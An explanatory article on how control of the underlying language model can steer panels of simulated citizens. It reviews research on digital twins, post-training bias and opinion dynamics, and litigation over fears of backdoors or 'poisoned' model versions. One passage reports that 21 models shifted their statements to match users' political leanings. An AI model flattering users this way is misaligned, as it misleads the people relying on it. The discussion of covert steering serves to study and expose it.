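# How Control of the Underlying Language Model Can Steer Simulated Deliberators

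## What simulated deliberators are and who controls their parts

A simulated deliberator is a language model that imitates how a particular person would reason and answer. An operator can put many of these imitations into one conversation, ask them a question about values or policy, and count their votes. The result resembles a citizens' assembly but takes minutes and costs very little. Usually one language model, the *underlying model*, generates every participant's words. Whoever chooses or trains that model, or writes the instructions around it, can shift the assembly's conclusions without changing any participant's biography. *Steering* is influence of this kind, in which a choice about the system moves the conclusions, rather than reasons put openly to the participants. It may be deliberate or accidental.

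### Why anyone would simulate people deliberating

The most ambitious motive comes from philosophers who write about the far future, among them Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They propose a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe, decides what it values before taking steps it cannot undo, such as settling other star systems. But people think slowly, and rivals may not wait. If the same thinking ran a thousand times faster, a thousand years of it would take one year.

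Brain emulation is the older idea for getting that speed. An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a person's mind by copying the structure and dynamics of their brain. Emulated people could in principle run fast and in many copies, but they would bring their own security problems. Nobody can currently emulate a human being. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) reports that work on uploading had reached nematodes and flies.

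Language-model imitations are a substitute for brain emulations that is easier to make, because they require only text by or about the person, not a brain scan. They reproduce what the person would say without reproducing the brain processes that make them say it.

The most developed plan is Jan Leike's, from a time when Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI. Its subtitle refers to an ideal that Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had set out for advanced AI: act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, takes a modest step in that direction. It starts from real mini-publics, small randomly selected groups of citizens who study an issue, argue about it and reach a decision. The plan has four steps:

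1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants for the factual work, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two on the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the recordings, so that it learns to argue as each person did, given that person's background text.
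4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and aggregate the results.

Simulated deliberators are meant to make it possible to deliberate on millions of small decisions, which would be too expensive with real people. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also estimated that a 2023 model produced text about 200 times more cheaply than a very fast typist on the US minimum wage, so a dollar would buy tens of hours of discussion. Leike did not want to replace human decisions on important matters, and he wanted the operator to keep checking some results against real people.

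Scholars of deliberative democracy who favour simulated mini-publics tend to ask for even less. In their version, the simulation helps people deliberate but makes no decisions. A trainee moderator can interrupt a simulated discussion to see how the group reacts. A health official facing a new virus can generate a draft discussion of quarantine rules within minutes and ask the affected communities to comment on it. These scholars hold that legitimacy requires disclosing the software, the training data, the prompts and the number of times the operator ran the simulation. The number of runs matters because an operator who runs a panel twenty times and publishes one transcript has chosen the conclusion, even without changing a word of it.

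Turchin and Sitelew designed their method for personal immortality, not public policy, but it gives the most detailed imitation of one individual. A *sideload* is a model of a living person that the person builds by writing a book-length prompt of facts about themselves, talking to the result and correcting it. By a rough estimate, Turchin's own sideload got 70 percent of facts and 20 percent of the "vibe" right after about a month. Turchin and Sitelew list dependence on company-owned language models and cloud services as one drawback. They also distinguish the sideload, meaning the personality, from the AI that runs it, which may contain far more knowledge than the person has. The company controls that AI, even though the person corrects the personality.

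### One run from start to finish

Suppose a government wants advice on how much the present generation should give up for people who will live centuries from now. It commissions a panel of 100 simulated citizens, each based on a long interview with a living person. At the end, each simulated citizen must name a share of national income, between 0 and 20 percent, to set aside for distant generations.

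Before the government places its order, a developer has already trained a *pretrained model* to continue text, and this model supplies most of what the citizens will be able to say. All 100 will draw their arguments about debt, climate, grandchildren and economic growth from the text it was trained on. The model expresses views that are common in that text fluently, but it is liable to turn rare ones into stereotypes. Leike expected fine-tuning to reduce this weakness but not easily remove it.

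*Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a settled character. The D.C. Circuit, an American appeals court, describes how one developer does this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains its Claude models to conform to a written constitution, which its chief science officer described as a set of normative principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Its chief executive said the aim is a model with an "identity, character, values, and personality". The constitution is public, but *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) points out that Anthropic has not published the technical details of how it currently trains on it, beyond saying that Claude uses the document to write example conversations and rank possible responses. In the panel, an assistant with its own leanings on fairness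 and prudence has to play a retired welder who thinks the future can look after itself. The figure the model would give if it were not playing the welder is its *default position*.

In *fine-tuning*, which is optional, the operator trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, as in Leike's third step. Leike conceded that the people who record those deliberations would have much more influence on the results than everybody else.

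The next part is the *persona record*, which here is the edited interview. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) breaks a personality clone into six overlapping components: its dispositions, its memory, the machinery that generates its behaviour, the way experience changes it, the immediate context, and outside events with lasting consequences for it. The interview supplies memories and some dispositions, but very little about how the welder changes his mind. The underlying model has to fill that in, and changing one's mind is a good part of what deliberation is for. Leike also counted simulated changes of mind among the hard technical problems.

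*Scaffolding* is everything around the model: the briefing paper, turn order, memory, moderator and stopping rule. Leike proposes having one AI system write an encyclopedia-style briefing and another moderate impartially. If the operator also uses the underlying model for those jobs, the same leanings shape the evidence, the moderation and the debate.

The scaffolding also includes the rule for counting votes. Leike considered discussion until a compromise emerges, ordinary voting, and quadratic voting, which lets a minority put more weight on the issues it cares about most. The rule can matter as much as the debate. If 60 citizens name 1 percent, 25 name 5 percent and 15 name 20 percent, the median is 1 percent but the mean is 4.85 percent.

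Control over these parts is spread unevenly, and so is the view of them. The table shows the usual arrangement.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What the imitated person can see | What a reader of the transcript can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Developer | The model's name, seldom its data | The same |
| Post-training | Developer | Published principles, if there are any | The same, plus effects that blend into every speaker's words |
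| Fine-tuning | Operator, sometimes through the developer's service | Their own recordings, if they made any | Nothing, unless the operator publishes the data |
| Hosting | Developer or cloud company | Almost nothing | At most an odd refusal or gap |
| Persona record | Operator, who selects and edits | Their own record, if the operator shares it | Often a summary, for privacy |
| Briefing and procedure | Operator; the government sets the question | Whatever the operator discloses | The moderator's turns, but no hidden instructions or discarded runs |
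| Vote count | Government sets the rule, operator applies it | The rule and the result | Enough to recount, if the votes are public |

Hosting has its own row because the company that runs the model can change what the simulated citizens say without retraining anything. Turchin and Sitelew complained that most services offering large models ran filters that flagged ordinary private thoughts, particularly sex and swearing. Such filters may make a blunt citizen sound less blunt in the transcript.

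Enlarging a simulated panel reduces random errors but not a bias that the underlying model gives to every citizen. Suppose each simulated citizen misses the real person's preferred figure by about five percentage points, in a random direction and independently of the others. Averaging over 100 citizens reduces that error to about half a point. If the model also adds two points to every citizen's figure, the average rises by the full two points, whether the panel has 100 citizens or 10,000. A developer who changes the model's character may therefore shift every citizen, while an operator who edits one interview shifts only one.

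### Steering, bias and design

The same two-point shift could be deliberate or accidental. A ministry that wants a high figure might secretly fine-tune the model on the most generous speeches from its pilot sessions. Or a developer might train an assistant to be considerate, for reasons unrelated to the panel, and that training might affect every simulated citizen's answer. Even though nobody intended the shift in the second case, the government would still receive the wrong advice about what its citizens think.

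Some choices that affect the result are legitimate because every deliberation needs them, such as how to write the briefing and which voting rule to use. Whether such a choice counts as steering depends mostly on whether the people in charge announced it, with reasons, before they knew which answer it favoured, and whether participants could object. Leike suggested that an operator might make simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they imitate, and admitted that this makes the imitation less faithful. Doing this could be either legitimate or steering. If the government publishes the instruction, readers can allow for it, but otherwise they will mistake an engineered consensus for a real one.

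Leike wrote that the incentives behind a simulated deliberation depend heavily on who builds it, and listed unclear responsibility as a drawback, since no person made the decision and there is nobody to blame. The proposed remedy was to publish the discussions and let anyone rerun them with other backgrounds, protocols and voting rules. That would expose a biased choice of citizens fairly well, but it would do less about bias in the underlying model, because every rerun on the same model would keep that bias.

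### The dispute over who controls Claude

American courts have had to decide whether a developer's influence over its own model makes the developer a security risk. The case put on record who can do what to a working model, though it concerns military use rather than simulated citizens. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused two, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. An internal memo warned that the department would be operating a black box with possible "hidden biases or backdoors".

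Anthropic responded that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks, as AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reported in April. The government did not rebut its evidence for this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model or read the department's prompts. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then narrowed its case to the fear that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

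On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that the statute at issue, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", applies to covert acts and not to open insistence on contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute before it is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label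 Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the May hearing, he had been less interested in remote tampering than in the next version of Claude, remarking that AI three months on would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

The judges disagreed mainly over motive. The majority held that what Anthropic does to the model matters regardless of why, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the statute to intentional subversion by deceptive means. Anyone who commissions a panel of simulated citizens faces a similar choice. Under the majority's approach, a developer's published principles count as influence over the panel, just as a secret backdoor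 would. Under Henderson's, neither those principles nor an accidental lean that moved all 100 answers would count. If the aim is to learn what citizens think, the effect on the answers spoils the result whatever the motive, though motive and openness still matter a great deal in deciding whom to trust with the next run.

Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

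## How much of a simulated person's answer comes from the underlying model

No persona record covers everything. The welder on the government's panel may have talked for two hours about work, marriage and money without mentioning people who will live centuries from now. When the moderator asks his simulation for a percentage about them, the underlying model still has to produce one, and it uses its default position where the interview contains no relevant evidence. Whoever chose the model therefore has the most influence on questions that the person's interview didn't address.

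A weighted average gives a rough picture of this:

*simulated answer = w × default position + (1 − w) × the answer the record points to*

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the record becomes less informative. Suppose the welder's interview points to 2 percent, the model's default position is 8 percent, and w is 0.5. The simulated welder then names 5 percent. If the operator switches to a model with a default position of 12 percent, he names 7 percent, even though his interview is unchanged. If the interview contains nothing relevant, w is 1 and the same switch moves his answer by the full four points, from 8 to 12 percent.

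Language models don't calculate this average, and w would vary from question to question. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe their results in much the same way in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, treating the model on its own as a prior, or starting guess, which the personal record then updates. Researchers can test how far the record moves the guess, and two large studies have produced rather different results.

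### Two large tests of personal records

Peng and colleagues worked with a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers made a "digital twin" of each person by putting their answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the people and on their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. They had preregistered the studies, publicly fixing the outcomes in advance.

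*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate them. When the model predicted an answer to a survey question, the researchers removed that question from the record.

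The studies score accuracy differently. Park and colleagues count exact matches. Peng and colleagues give partial credit by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

| Information about the person | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation | Park and colleagues: exact matches |
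|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 | 35% |
| None, the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 | – |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 60.4% |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | – | – | 79.5% |

In the first study, the model's accuracy with a person's full record is 0.119 higher than that of random answers. The model achieves 0.105 of that gain, or about 88 percent, with no information about the person. Fourteen demographic facts add another 10 percent of the gain. The rest of the record adds less than 2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

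A default position can score well simply because people agree with each other, so the 88 percent figure doesn't mean that the model decides 88 percent of each answer. The distances between answers are more direct evidence of the model's influence. On average, the answers of twins with full records were 0.175 of the scale away from the answers the model gave with no record, but 0.252 away from the real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Both results suggest that w was large.

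The record matters more for the correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people. The correlation more than doubles when twins are built from a full record instead of none. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen while accuracy barely changes. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, so each is off by one. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one each but in the right order.

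A panel's operator can learn something from the interviews about which citizens are more generous than others, though a correlation of 0.197 is weak (Peng and colleagues liken it to the correlation between height and intelligence). The interviews helped much less with getting the average level right, which a government needs if it wants a figure for the budget. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as precise as asking ten real people. If the real citizens' preferred figures had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the panel would typically be wrong by almost two points, however many twins the operator ran.

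Park and colleagues found that the information given to the model about each person played a much larger role. Simulations based only on demographics were hardly more accurate than giving every participant the sample's most common answer, which matched participants' actual answers 59.3 percent of the time. Using interviews and surveys together raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, closing about 65 percent of the gap between the demographic simulations and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The typical error in the average answer fell from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16.

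They also repeated the comparison with the model's default position, using 200 participants. Simulations built from demographics matched a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 75 percent of the time, but matched the actual person only 61 percent of the time. This agrees with Peng and colleagues. With the interview and survey added, the simulations matched the generic one 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent. So a good enough record can outweigh the model's default position, at least on questions like these.

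Training helps a little more. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions used in the test. This raised its score from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. When they fine-tuned it with demographics instead of the full records, it scored only 62.2 percent.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how closely the test questions matched the record. The General Social Survey and the interview both covered religion, politics, family and work. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had nearly duplicated. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, a participant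 who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half of the questions, the model had to rely on something else.

The first version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, included an exploratory check of how much answers to related questions help a simulation. Simulations built from the survey answers of 100 participants matched the participants' own answers 64.3 percent of the time when the researchers removed only the question being tested, and 60.2 percent of the time when they removed the whole block of related questions.

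Peng and colleagues deliberately chose topics further from the participants' records, such as hiring algorithms and hidden surcharges, on which a personality questionnaire offers few clues. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on as many as 650 participants' real answers to the new questions. Its predictions for the other participants still correlated with their actual answers at less than 0.29. Much of the weakness therefore comes from information missing from the records, which a better language model could not recover.

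Scores also depend on the measure. Giving partial credit for near misses raises the score of a default position, because a middling answer is never very far from anyone's. If people's answers were spread evenly across a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75, slightly more than the twins with full records did. Counting only exact matches gives such answers less credit. There is also a commercial interest, since three of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after the study had been designed and its data collected.

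A Dutch study falls in between. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that surveys the same households year after year, building personas from answers given before 2023 and testing them on later ones. On the panel's recurring questions about health, work, politics and other subjects, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers with no information about the respondent and 50.7 percent with background facts. Adding a summary of past answers and the past answers most relevant to each question raised this to 53.1 percent. The records improved the match to the overall distribution of answers more than the match to individual answers. The personas did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers, where the model's default answer is least likely to match the person's.

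One of Park and colleagues' own tests supports the same conclusion. Their participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to someone else. The rich record did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey added, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody. Stated attitudes are evidently a poor guide to what a person will do when money is at stake, which is a concern for anyone who simulates a vote on giving up income for strangers.

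The questions in a long reflection would be even further from what most people's records cover. Few interviews contain evidence of a person's views on whether to settle other star systems or how to weigh a trillion possible lives against the people alive now. The results of Peng and colleagues are probably the better guide on such questions.

### What the default position favours, and what a new model changes

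If the model fills the gaps, the direction of its bias matters. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were more likely than the people they imitated to believe that others are fair and trustworthy. They were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone and more favourable to government regulation of fees, but also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. They were also too well informed, often answering factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes.

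The direction of the default position depends on the question and on the model, so an operator has to measure it for the question at hand. A simulated panel will not necessarily be too generous to future generations, for example. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulated choices leaned too far towards whatever earned the player the most. Their study also found little party-political lean. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations were 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than the participants, and the simulations with full records were 0.01 more conservative.

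Park and colleagues built all their simulations of 1,052 people with GPT-4o and later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, so their supplement gives some idea of how changing the model affects simulations of the same people. The newer model was on average 4.1 points more accurate on the General Social Survey. The gain was about the same whether the model had only demographics or the full record, so it seems to come from better general guesses rather than better use of the person's own words.

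The change also affected how much the simulated people disagreed with each other. With only demographics, GPT-4o's answers had 94 percent of the spread of the human answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's had 70 percent. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 91 and 87 percent. The choice of model affected the panel's diversity much less when the record of each person was richer, as the weighted average would predict. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model, because the GPT-4o version also used a longer prompt and notes that the model had written about each participant.

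A smaller comparison, with 50 participants, held the prompt fixed. Accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Claude Opus 5.5 at about 70 percent. Jia and colleagues also found only small differences between the three models they tried, at most 3.1 points on the recurring questions when the models had the same kind of record. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

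These results are reassuring about accuracy, and they count against the idea that any change of model greatly changes a panel's answers. They are less informative about steering, because two models that each get 30 percent of answers wrong can err on different answers or in opposite directions. An operator could choose whichever of two equally accurate models gives the more convenient average, and could truthfully report that the chosen model is as good as any on the market.

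### An assistant playing someone else

Nearly all the models in these studies had been through post-training. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions to see how post-training affects imitation. They asked the models 59 economic questions from a 2019 survey of Americans. The models answered in their own words, sometimes as a member of a particular group, such as Republicans or people with high incomes. Another language model then sorted the replies into the survey's four answer options.

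The post-trained models were further from the real distribution of answers than the pretrained models in every comparison. Matching the human distribution would require moving about 25 to 27 percent of the pretrained models' answers to another option, compared with 37 to 46 percent for the post-trained models. Post-training also narrowed the range of what the models said, and their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other in wording. Raising the randomness setting did not fix this.

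Post-training also exaggerated the differences between groups. The pretrained models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A model can exaggerate disagreement between groups while narrowing the range of opinion within them. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans call something a major problem. If a model makes this 70 and 30 percent, it doubles the gap between the parties and makes each party more unanimous. A panel built this way would have fewer dissenters in each party and less common ground between them. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, similarly summarizes the research as showing that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

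Using pretrained models does not easily solve this problem. On the measure above, they did about as well as an even split across the four options, which would require moving 27 percent of answers, although they did clearly better on a measure that treats a near miss as less serious. The models in the study were also fairly small. Developers do not release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so an operator who wants the most capable model has to accept the developer's post-training too.

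The post-trained models were usually better when the researchers asked them directly to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. The models had information about Republicans, but much of it was missing from their answers when they spoke as Republicans. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that this may be "second-order simulation", in which the model plays an assistant that plays the Republican. The assistant's own habits would then affect everything the Republican says. They have not tested this, and they mention the simpler possibility that post-training makes all output less varied, with no character involved.

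Some evidence about the assistant character comes from models' internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded this activity in three open models as they played 275 roles, and looked for the direction along which it varied most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant lay towards one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster lay towards the other. The model's ordinary assistant character was close to the extreme on the consultant side. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction in the pretrained version of one model, so post-training seems to have moved the model to a position along it that already existed.

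The traits furthest from the assistant included flippant, petty and irreverent, and the nearest included calm and methodical. If the assistant does affect how the model plays other people, it should distort an irritable citizen more than a patient one. This is still a guess, because Lu and colleagues located the assistant relative to these traits but did not show that the model plays other characters through it. They also concluded that post-training ties models to the assistant only loosely.

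Their experiments revealed another means of control, however. Adding a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity pushed it away from the assistant character and made it more likely to take on other identities completely. When it was pushed further, its responses tended to become mystical and theatrical. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines could make this kind of adjustment without changing the model's training or any persona record, and the transcript would contain only the resulting words.

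### Differences between developers and countries

Models' default positions vary with who made them. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, the researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourable its writer seemed towards the figure. None of the models had a persona record, so the study measured something close to their default positions.

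The largest differences were geographical. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Western models as a group rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups higher than models from Arab countries did.

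Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures with progressive social values, while xAI's Grok preferred figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok in this respect, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was warmer towards figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan towards figures associated with central planning. Wenxiaoyan also leaned more towards China and Russia, perhaps because it mainly serves the Chinese market.

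Since these models date from 2024, the rankings may well have changed. Buyl and colleagues also could not say what caused the differences, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is right, these leanings come more from the developer's choices than from internet text.

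Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of the models biased, because they doubt that there is a neutral position to measure bias from. A panel's operator therefore cannot avoid the problem by finding a neutral model. The operator has to pick some default position, and the language of the discussion also shifts it. For a Swiss panel, a model might fill the same gaps differently in French than in English.

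It is harder to say how much this would affect a panel's conclusions, because Buyl and colleagues measured models speaking as themselves, not as particular people. By the weighted average above, if the records were good enough to lower w to 0.25, a four-point difference between two default positions would shift the panel by only one point. On a question the records do not cover, it would shift the panel by the full four points.

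The default position can also shift. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models and found that all of them changed what they said to suit the user's political leanings, as La Banca (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*. Even if a developer published a model's answers to neutrally worded questions, those answers could differ from the ones that fill the gaps when a moderator with evident sympathies asks the question.

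## Where a simulated discussion ends up, and why

The weighted average in the previous section describes a single answer. In a discussion, the underlying model writes every turn, so it can affect the result each time somebody speaks. Suppose that in each round the model moves every speaker a tenth of the remaining distance towards the answer it favours. The speakers will have covered 41 percent of the original distance after five rounds and 88 percent after twenty, although no single turn would look odd to someone reading the transcript.

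Other influences could limit how far the speakers' views shift. Their persona records stay in the prompt throughout, and other participants may give them good reasons to reconsider. Several research groups have fitted equations to simulated discussions to separate these influences.

### Three rules for how opinions change

The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules come from older research on how opinions spread through human groups. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, compare them with a new rule of their own. Their simulated participants, or agents, form a ring in which each agent hears only one neighbour. Let x be an agent's current position on a scale from 0 to 1, n its neighbour's current position and s the position the agent started from. The three rules are then:

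- DeGroot: *new x = x + α(n − x)*
- Friedkin–Johnsen: *new x = λ[x + α(n − x)] + (1 − λ)s*
- Hidden anchor: *new x = x + α(n − x) + β(b − x)*

Here α is the fraction of the distance to its neighbour that the agent moves in each round. With several neighbours, the rules add one such term for each. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how willing the agent is to leave its starting position. When λ is 0 the agent never moves, and when λ is 1 the rule becomes DeGroot's. The hidden anchor, b, is a position that keeps attracting the agent whatever its neighbour says, and β is the fraction of the distance to b that this attraction moves the agent in each round. Pokharel and Dantu let each agent have its own b and β.

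Under the first two rules, nobody can leave the group's initial range of opinions, because each new position is an average of positions already inside that range (provided α is not too large). Under the hidden-anchor rule, the whole group can leave that range, since b may lie outside it.

Suppose three agents start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model pulls all of them towards the same anchor with β = 0.34. In a ring, each agent's position counts once as its own and once as somebody's neighbour, so the α terms cancel when we take the average. That leaves a simple formula:

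*mean after k rounds = b + (0.5 − b) × 0.66ᵏ*

| Rounds | Mean with anchor at 0.9 | Mean with anchor at 0.1 | Mean with no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With the anchor at 0.9, the group's average ends up above the highest position anyone held at the start. An operator who swapped in a model with its anchor at 0.1 would get nearly the opposite conclusion from the same three participants. Since α has dropped out of the formula, the average is the same whether or not the agents listen to each other. If they ignored each other, the agent that started at 0.2 would still reach 0.81.

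*Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if an agent responds only to its peers' answers, and their average belief matches its own, its expected belief stays the same from round to round. Individual discussions can still shift by chance, but if many shift in the same direction, something other than the exchange of answers is probably the cause.

### How well the anchor rule fits

The value 0.34 comes from a medical task, not a debate about values. Pokharel and Dantu gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked them to choose among 42 diseases, then to reconsider five times after seeing a neighbour's answer. They ran ten cases, three times each, on three open models. The average fitted pull was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three models.

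They then checked whether the values fitted to some runs of a case could predict how opinions changed in a run left out of the fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average change, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
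| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor rule predicted well only for Llama, probably because Llama's anchors usually lay well outside the range of starting opinions. The other two models' anchors were mostly close to that range, where anchors are hard to tell apart from ordinary stubbornness. In 77 percent of Llama's runs, some agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with about a quarter of runs for the other two models. Llama was still the least accurate of the three.

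Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they infer the anchor from the agents' answers and have not found it inside the model, and that the estimates within a single run are very uncertain. Their agents also had no persona records, so 0.34 illustrates what a moderate pull can do but is not a measurement for a panel of citizens.

There is better evidence of a shared pull on political topics. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had 30 agents post messages to each other about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted the older rules with and without one extra opinion that attracts every agent. Adding this opinion cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion in new runs by up to 88 percent, although it made predictions slightly worse for Gemma on climate change. The agents' starting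 opinions had almost no lasting weight, even though the prompts kept reminding them of those opinions. Probine and colleagues warn that the extra opinion may reflect their prompts and how they measured opinions, as well as the models' leanings.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran much longer discussions, with 20 agents and 80 rounds on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents usually reached a consensus, but it depended more on the topic than on their initial opinions. They tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism. The DeGroot rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against in 32 percent of cases, no better than guessing.

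*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) tested six models in two-person dialogues on twelve topics. For most of the models, the pull towards the model's own stance was the strongest influence, ahead of the other speaker's opinion. The two speakers generally converged, but with Grok they stayed about as far apart as they began.

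### Discussions in which nobody hears anybody else

Most of those agents had little more than an assigned opinion, and many of the models were small or old. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a simulated panel. It used six models, most of them current: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the agents spoke and voted without first working through the question in writing.

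The 640 personas came from a synthetic collection based on Korean census data, and each had a short life story. The researchers took eight policy questions from national surveys and reduced each to a choice between two positions. They put the personas in rooms of six, usually with three on each side. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round every persona spoke once after reading everything said so far. The personas voted privately before the debate and after each round.

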